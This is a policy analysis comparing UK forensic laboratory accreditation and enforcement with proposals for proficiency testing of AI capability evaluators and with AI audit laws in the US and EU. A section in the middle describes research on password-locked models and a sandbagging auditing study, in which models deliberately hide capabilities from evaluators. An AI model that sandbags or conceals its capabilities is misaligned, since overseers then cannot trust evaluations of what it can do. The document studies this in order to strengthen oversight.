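A consensus of experts should be better, provided the experts are better at elicitation and don't all work in the same way. A 2024 mistake at Key Forensic Services, which was testing drivers' blood for drugs, shows why independence matters. The laboratory used the same batch of reference material to calibrate its instruments and to prepare the samples that checked them. If the batch had been wrong, the check would not have revealed the error. According to Pugh, an independent review concluded that the mistake had not invalidated any case results. Version 2 of the Code requires laboratories to use material from different manufacturers or, if that is impossible, different lots. AI evaluators that share a software library and write prompts in similar ways could also agree on a wrong answer.

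The organiser could instead set the standard at the highest score that any participant achieves without cheating. This fits AI better than an average, because a genuine success proves what the model can do. In the example with six evaluators, the one that got 62% would set the standard and the others would fail. But the highest score is partly luck. If six equally good evaluators each ran 100 exercises, and chance gave their scores the full standard deviation of 4.9 points, the best score would be about six points above their true average. The organiser would therefore need to rerun the winning set-up before using its score to judge anyone else. Even then, a better team might have got more out of the model.

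### Models with a known capability

The closest AI equivalent to preparing a blood sample with a known alcohol content is to build a model with a known capability and hide that capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so anyone with the password could measure the full capability. They found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the capability without the password.

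A proficiency test could use a model that performs worse without a password. The organiser would measure the share of exercises it solves with the password, take that as the assigned value, and then give the model to evaluators without the password. If the assigned value were 60%, the standard deviation 5 percentage points and an evaluator's result 25%, the z-score would be −7. The organiser would not have to assume that the other evaluators' results were correct.

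However, a model that hides its capability behind a password may not behave like an ordinary model that needs better tools or more tokens. The test might mostly show whether the evaluator had tried further training, which an outside evaluator can't do if the developer only lets it send prompts. An evaluator could be very good at getting ordinary models to perform at their best and still do badly on this test.

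*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, describes something close to a proficiency test with known answers. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden capabilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which could make them look like they were sandbagging.

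A proficiency test should include models that lack the capability as well as models that hide it, because otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting every model as dangerous. The organiser could also include an older model that other teams have studied thoroughly, as a check on ordinary elicitation. An evaluator that recovered the hidden capability but did badly with the older model would have shown little more than an ability to unlock models.

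### Leaks and small numbers

Test material needs to stay secret until the test is over, and ideally afterwards. An organiser testing video examiners can film another car at a new speed for each test, but one testing AI evaluators may need months to replace a simulated network whose solutions have leaked. According to AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible in evaluation but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive data, including cyber datasets, to prevent misuse and contamination.

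The organiser could reduce the risk by using a model that evaluators can run on their own computers, so that the exercises never pass through a developer's systems. It could also keep the same network and change the model for each round. That would be cheaper, but returning participants would remember the network's weak points, which might improve their scores.

Having few participants is a problem mainly for tests that rely on consensus. If evaluators' results typically differ by 5 points, a robust average of five results has an uncertainty of about 2.8 points. By a common rule of thumb, this uncertainty should be less than 0.3 times the permitted standard deviation, or 1.5 points if that deviation is also 5. That would take about 18 evaluators. The speed-estimation inquiry had more than enough organisations, but it might be hard to recruit 18 AI evaluators with the skills needed for a test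 based on attacking simulated networks.

In a small field, participants may also know one another well enough to compare answers before submitting them. The 1993 protocol for proficiency tests from IUPAC, the international chemistry body, includes a section on collusion and falsification. The organiser could give evaluators models with different hidden capabilities, so that an answer copied from another team would be wrong. The organiser would then need to know each model's capabilities, because it could no longer use the participants' consensus as the correct answer.

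### When evaluators know it is a test

In an open test, the laboratory knows it is being tested and can assign its best examiner, repeat the work and add extra checks. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the material as an ordinary case. In 2014, about 95% of publicly funded American crime laboratories used open tests and about 10% used blind ones, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

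In an early blind study, the US Centers for Disease Control arranged for 13 laboratories that worked for drug-treatment programmes to receive disguised urine samples. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reported that their error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The results are too old to be much evidence about laboratories now, but they show how widely routine performance can vary.

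*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl and colleagues, 2020) describes more recent tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas, where quality staff submitted 973 disguised samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. So a laboratory can keep such tests secret, at least if it is busy and the organiser knows exactly what an ordinary case looks like.

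*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 disguised cases in which Houston examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but when the right answer was either "same gun" or "different guns", examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive. Some of the evidence may have been too poor to support an answer, and an examiner who says so is doing the job properly. An AI evaluator could also avoid outright errors by reporting that it "found no evidence" of a capability. An organiser who knew that the model had the capability would have to count that answer as a miss.

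To test an AI evaluator blind, the accreditation body could choose a model with a known capability, have a developer commission what looks like an ordinary evaluation of it, and score the result. The evaluator would have to consent in advance to occasional blind tests, and the accreditation body would have to make sure that a finding about the test model did not reach ministers as a real warning. The test could be expensive, since an assessment as deep as METR's at Anthropic occupies a small team for many weeks. The accreditation body would also have to trust the developer not to give the test away, since a developer might prefer an evaluator that misses things.

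It would be cheaper to check evaluators' past reports against later results. After a developer releases a model, other teams keep trying to get more out of it. If one of them gets the model to do a task that an evaluator had said it could not do, using the same version and a similar budget, the evaluator missed something. The evaluator could not have known which of its reports others would check, so this would work much like a blind test. The result would come too late for the original release decision, and some evaluators would look good only because nobody had tried hard to prove them wrong. But over several years, an accreditation body could record how often each evaluator's negative findings held up, provided that evaluators reported the model version, the tools and the token limit precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test.

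## Whether a legal duty makes laboratories comply

The Regulator gave digital forensics laboratories in England and Wales until 2017 to gain accreditation. Many missed the deadline and carried on working because nobody had the power to stop them. Accreditation became a legal duty under the Code in October 2023. Many organisations did not increase their efforts until then, according to Pugh's final annual report, which covers the year to July 2025. So the duty prompted laboratories to act when a voluntary deadline had not, much as the threat of a legal requirement had done with fingerprint bureaux in 2018. But by July 2025, most casework on phones, computers and specialist video still did not comply with the Code.

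### What the surveys measured

Gary Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025 that when he became Regulator in 2021, nobody had a list of the organisations he regulated. He began surveying organisations about how many cases they handled and whether the work complied. Two full surveys cover the year before the Code took effect and the year to July 2025. A smaller survey, of digital work only, covers the year in between. The table gives the estimated share of cases that complied.

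| Activity | Year to July 2023 | Year to July 2024 | Year to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from storage devices, including phones and computers | 19% | 37% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Routine recovery of CCTV footage | 22% | 21% | 59% |
| Crime-scene examination | 43% | No survey | 40% |
| DNA analysis | Over 90% | No survey | 99.99% |

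These figures are weak evidence of change, mainly because the Regulator's office changed how it counted. In 2023 it judged each activity by a single task, and a laboratory that fell short on that task counted as non-compliant for the whole activity. In 2025 it was supposed to count cases across all the tasks. Suppose a laboratory copies 900 phones a year by an accredited method and analyses 100 by an unaccredited one. If the 2023 count judged it on analysis, its score could rise from zero to 90% under the 2025 count without any change in its work.

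The annual report gives this change as a reason for the rise in the storage-device and video figures. But it also says the 2025 questionnaire led laboratories to report all their storage-device work as non-compliant if one task fell short, which is hard to reconcile with counting task by task. Some laboratories also counted devices instead of cases.

Only 80 of the 136 organisations registered on the survey platform replied. Those with poor compliance had the least reason to reply, so the true figures may be lower. If the others handled as many storage-device cases as the respondents, and none of their work complied, the true figure for 2025 would be about 17%.

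Other results in the survey show how easily reported compliance can change. Compliance in examining human biological material apparently rose from 35% to 99.6%, which the annual report attributes partly to changes in how organisations declared compliance. Only three organisations examine document handwriting, and compliance there fell from over 90% to 63% after one police force discovered that some of its staff were doing this work.

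The audio figure may have fallen without a fall in quality, because organisations can comply by following the National Police Chiefs' Council's framework for video evidence instead of gaining accreditation, and the survey probably missed many that did. The DNA figure can't be credited to the Code, because compliance was already above 90% before the duty took effect. Five organisations, four of them commercial, reported doing DNA analysis, while 57, including 39 police forces, reported examining storage devices.

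### Signs of real change

The better evidence is about the steps that lead to accreditation. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of specialist video units that reported having validated their methods rose from 10% to 27%, and the share that reported having competent practitioners rose from 20% to 68%. These figures are self-reported, and no organisation yet held accreditation for the analysis half of specialist video work. But laboratories usually gain accreditation for recovering data first and add analysis later, so this pattern is roughly consistent with slow progress.

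For storage devices, by contrast, the share of units with validated methods fell from 83% to 58%, apparently because the later surveys reached units outside the main digital laboratories. Pugh told peers that the laboratories themselves had alerted him to colleagues elsewhere in their forces who were ignoring the rules. He then wrote to each force's senior accountable individual and asked about everyone who did digital work. Some units asked him not to pass their answers to another unit in the same force. Finding these units was one of the more useful things the regime had done, even though measured compliance fell as he found more of them.

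Compliance improved most clearly in the routine recovery of CCTV footage, where it rose from 21% to 59% in a year. Front-line officers do much of this work, and their forces can comply by following the police chiefs' framework, which includes a training course. At first, many forces showed in their survey answers that they did not understand their own framework. Pugh and the assistant chief constable who had developed it worked together to make clear that Pugh's enforcement powers applied. By July 2025 almost 115,000 police personnel had completed the basic course.

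Completing a course doesn't show that an officer recovers footage properly, and the Regulator treats the number only as a rough guide to compliance. Still, forces responded quickly once they had a legal duty and a fairly cheap way to meet it. Laboratories that examine phones also had the duty, but they had no similarly cheap way to meet it.

Accreditation has also grown, but the rate of compliance has not. Matt Gantley of UKAS told peers that the number of accredited forensic organisations had risen from 71 in 2020 to 92, while the proportion complying with the Code had fallen from 68% to 67%.

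### Enforcement

By July 2025, almost two years after gaining the power to issue compliance notices, the Regulator had not issued one. Over the previous year he had used his milder power to demand information, serving five notices on four parties. Two of these only gave the recipients a legal basis for sharing sensitive case material. He served the other three after requests for the information had failed. All the investigations were still open at the end of that year.

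Organisations and members of the public referred 183 quality problems to the Regulator that year, and 149 were still open at the end of it. His office closed 98 referrals during the year, including 64 from the two previous years. Counting older cases, 245 referrals remained open, 40 of them from before the Act took effect. Some were probably minor, but the Regulator had only nine staff and a budget of about £945,000, and an office that size can't investigate many laboratories at once. By December 2025 the team had grown to 14.

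The lack of notices reflects policy as well as a shortage of staff. Pugh wrote in his first statutory annual report that he would generally use his powers as a last resort, partly so that laboratories and police forces would keep reporting their own mistakes. Such self-referrals made up 77% of the year's total. If laboratories and forces expected punishment, they might report less, and the Regulator would learn about bad work only when someone else noticed it. He can also get results by asking, as when fifteen police organisations stopped estimating speeds from video after he wrote to them about the risks.

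This is a good reason for leniency towards a laboratory that admits a mistake, but a weaker one when a laboratory has put off accreditation for eight years. A manager deciding whether to pay for validation this year or next would have noticed that nobody had yet received a compliance notice. Marc Bailey, Pugh's successor, told peers that his powers were adequate. He would still like a more formal power to inspect, and penalties scaled to an organisation's size so that large ones could not disregard them.

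The Act's second sanction does not depend on the Regulator. An expert whose work does not comply must declare this in court. But if two-thirds of storage-device cases do not comply, such declarations are normal, and a judge can learn little from one about whether this laboratory is worse than others. Bailey also found that police and lawyers meant different things by a declaration of compliance, and his office has been working on wording that both can use.

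### The crime-scene deadline

The Regulator has also applied the Code to a whole field that was not ready for it. Sexual assault referral centres came under the Code in October 2025. Of the 52 centres, 45 replied to a survey in spring 2025, and of those, none had gained accreditation and fewer than a fifth had validated their methods. Pugh kept to the date anyway, and expected most centres to start by declaring that they did not comply.

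For crime-scene examination, by contrast, Version 2 of the Code had already removed the accreditation requirement until April 2027. When the Regulator's specialist group discussed the timing in September 2024, members agreed that 18 months might be too short for some organisations, but that forces might give accreditation a lower priority if the gap were longer. In June 2026, Bailey suspended the April 2027 deadline. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's Notification* (2026) explains that many organisations needed more flexibility to adapt their working practices, staff assessments and quality systems.

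Two milestones replaced the deadline. By 6 April 2027, each organisation must have a single framework for assessing its staff's competence in managing a scene and recovering fingermarks, footwear marks and material for DNA analysis. The framework must apply at every site and to every type of crime. By 2 October 2027, the organisation must also base its precautions against contamination on risk and keep notes in proportion to the case.

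An organisation that meets both milestones still does not comply with the Code, and its staff must continue to declare their non-compliance. Bailey considers, however, that meeting both milestones reduces the risk from non-compliance sufficiently. The notice sets no new date for accreditation.

A force that had spent money preparing for April 2027 may see this as a reward for those that had not. It also repeats the lesson of 2017, that a laboratory that waits may find the deadline gone. But the milestones are better than another missed deadline. They begin with the work that Bailey thinks poses the greatest risk to justice, and a force can't meet the first milestone by putting forward only its best site. They also give the Regulator something to check in 2027, when he might otherwise have had only a long list of organisations without accreditation.

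### Why the duty was not enough

Cost is the most obvious explanation, although nobody has measured it. Each chief constable decides how much of the force's budget to spend on forensic work, and Bailey had received no breakdown of what compliance would require. Support for forces is shrinking too. FCN's annual report for 2025/26 records cuts to its workforce. FCN estimates that it saved more than £550,000 by writing documents, such as a comparison of the two versions of the Code, once for everyone.

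The Regulator has also held back from extending the duty for fear of the cost. The Code sets no specific requirements for case review, in which experts re-examine forensic evidence, often for the defence. Sole traders and tiny firms with precarious funding do most of this work. Pugh thought that regulating them now could put the service at risk, though case review is one of the main ways that errors by accredited laboratories are discovered.

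Laboratories are also short of staff. In February 2026 Bailey told the Regulator's digital specialist group that trained examiners were leaving, especially those who work with images of child sexual abuse and sexual violence, because repeated exposure to the material was harming them. Experienced examiners are often best able to validate a method, so each departure can delay accreditation as well as casework.

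Casework is already delayed by a backlog of more than 20,000 devices, which has barely improved since 2019, according to Solicitor News' *National scandal looms as forensic science system found in crisis* (2026). A manager who takes two examiners off casework to validate methods can expect complaints from detectives within weeks, while the benefit may take years to appear. The police do have some control over the backlog, though. FCN reports evidence that a significant proportion of digital examinations contribute nothing to the outcome of an investigation, and has funding to study how forces could better choose which devices to examine.

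Some members of the specialist group also blamed the assessments. They said UKAS assessors apply the same standard differently, and they treated this as a separate problem from standards that fit digital work badly. The group made accreditation its first priority for further work, including the consistency of assessments and the way schedules divide up the work. Its minutes give no examples of inconsistent decisions, so it is hard to judge how much inconsistency has delayed laboratories.

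Laboratories had known since 2011 that accreditation was coming, and none of these explanations accounts for the years they lost before 2023. Pugh had little sympathy for organisations that said they lacked resources, and told peers that anyone who wanted to do forensic science should find the money to do it properly. But some forces were trying to get their laboratories accredited and having difficulty, as a UK Parliament committee noted before the Act.

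The best explanation may be that everyone knew the police laboratories would stay open. If the Regulator banned a large force's laboratory from examining phones, other laboratories would have to examine them, and those have backlogs of their own. Suspects would wait longer for trial, and some cases would probably collapse. Bailey said he knew of no force giving up forensic science and called the idea "nonsense", since the police need it even to collect evidence. A threat to close these laboratories is therefore not very credible, and a legal duty does not make it much more credible.

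DNA analysis is different because it is a well-defined laboratory task, and the few organisations that do it, most of them commercial, had adopted quality systems long before the Code. Digital work is spread across specialist laboratories, local police units and individual detectives. Police inspectors recommended bringing all of a force's digital forensics into its forensic department, but Pugh said many forces were still resisting. He did not think accreditation could ever cover every detective who recovers data from a phone. He wanted lighter rules for simple work and stricter ones for deleted or complex data.

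### The plan for a national service

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (February 2026) followed up the committee's 2019 inquiry. The committee found that many of the earlier problems remained and some had become worse. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* quotes its description of police provision as "patchy, inconsistent and lacking in oversight". Ministers admitted they had a limited view of the country's forensic capacity, quality and spending.

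A commercial laboratory can also be hard to close. Eurofins, a private company, does more than 80% of the forensic work that the police send outside. *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026) reports that peers doubted a regulator with 14 staff could challenge the company. If the Regulator banned Eurofins from a type of work, the police might have nowhere else to send it.

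The UK Government's white paper on police reform, published shortly before the Lords report, proposes a National Police Service. The Justice Gap reported that the plan would put police forensic work under a national lead with a legal mandate to deliver it. The Institute for Government thought national delivery should be more efficient and could remove a major bottleneck in investigations.

A national service might improve compliance more than stronger penalties would. It could validate a method once, train staff to use it everywhere and put one person in charge of the money. It would also remove the excuse that another unit in the same force had ignored the rules. But the Regulator would then oversee one state provider and one dominant company, and could not realistically close either.

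Independence is also in dispute. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop objected that the plan places forensic science firmly within policing and the prosecution. Peers wanted what they called a "sterile corridor" between the police and the new service, as in Scotland. Miller describes the government as less keen on that idea, preferring to rely on the Regulator.

The new service will not be fully in place until 2034, 17 years after the original digital deadline. Peers therefore wanted a National Institute for Forensic Science set up in 2026 to oversee good practice, preserve rare skills and assess capacity. According to Miller, the government largely ignored the proposal in its April 2026 response.

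### What the AI laws require

Legislators have begun to require outside checks on AI, but they put the duty on the developer. A developer can break these laws by failing to arrange an audit or publish a document, while an evaluator that does poor work generally does not break them. The Forensic Science Regulator Act puts the duty on whoever does the forensic work, so a laboratory that does poor work is itself in breach of the Code.

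California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the least. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

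New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most such reports. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes them annual from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This comes closest to the forensic regime, because developers can't opt out. The audit may still mainly compare what a company did with what it promised. Whether anyone checks the quality of the company's dangerous-capability evaluations will depend on what Illinois expects the audit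 to cover and on how well the auditor understands such evaluations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most demanding provisions on evaluation itself. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk being tested, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

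Under the code, a company may do without external evaluators in two main cases. The first is when its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

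The second exception is sensible, since a company can't hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But it lets a company skip the check when evaluators are scarce, and the company makes the first judgement about who is qualified. If there were a public list of accredited evaluators, a company that claimed to have found nobody would have to explain why no one on the list was suitable.

None of these laws appears to require accreditation. No accreditation body seems to offer it for dangerous-capability evaluations, so legislators would have had no scheme to refer to. British ministers did have an existing standard and an accreditation body, UKAS, when they made accreditation a legal duty, yet most digital casework still did not comply.

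### Fewer organisations, larger fines, scarcer assessors

The AI laws would be easier to police in that they involve fewer organisations. Probably no more than a dozen or so companies are both large enough and advanced enough to face the main duties in the three states, and most are well known. A regulator would not need a survey to find them, and would not discover an overlooked team training frontier models. There are also far fewer specialist evaluators than the 136 forensic organisations on the Regulator's platform, so an accreditation body could probably visit every evaluator in a year.

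The forensic Act has no fines, whereas California and New York can both fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to their main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. Bailey's worry about penalties that a big organisation could ignore applies even more strongly to these companies. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which a large company would find harder to ignore.

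Fines on developers would not necessarily make evaluators more careful. Losing accreditation could be the more serious penalty for an evaluator, provided that developers had to use accredited ones. An accreditation body could usually impose it without serious disruption, because no police investigation would stop if an AI evaluator lost its accreditation. But if only two or three evaluators could do a particular test, withdrawing accreditation from one might leave developers with hardly anyone to hire. The accreditation body would then hesitate to withdraw it, as the Regulator might with Eurofins.

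The AI side is weakest in its supply of assessors. UKAS carries out about 38,000 days of assessment a year across every field it covers. A typical forensic organisation needs about 15, so all 92 would take roughly 1,400. UKAS has to plan well ahead to find technical experts for each specialism, though in the established ones it can draw on people with long experience. The people best able to judge whether an evaluator got the most out of a model mostly work for AI developers, AISI or the evaluators themselves, so an accreditation body would struggle to find enough assessors with no stake in the result.

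Auditors would be scarce for the same reason, although few would be needed. Ten audits a year on the scale of METR's assessment of Anthropic would take about 275 weeks of work, or roughly six people working full time. It would be hard to find six people with the right skills whom developers would trust with their secrets and the public would trust to be independent.

Illinois has also left little time for evaluators to gain accreditation. The first digital forensics units waited 19 months on average. If a scheme for AI evaluators opened in January 2027, an evaluator that applied on the first day and waited as long would be accredited in August 2028, more than halfway through the first year of compulsory audits.
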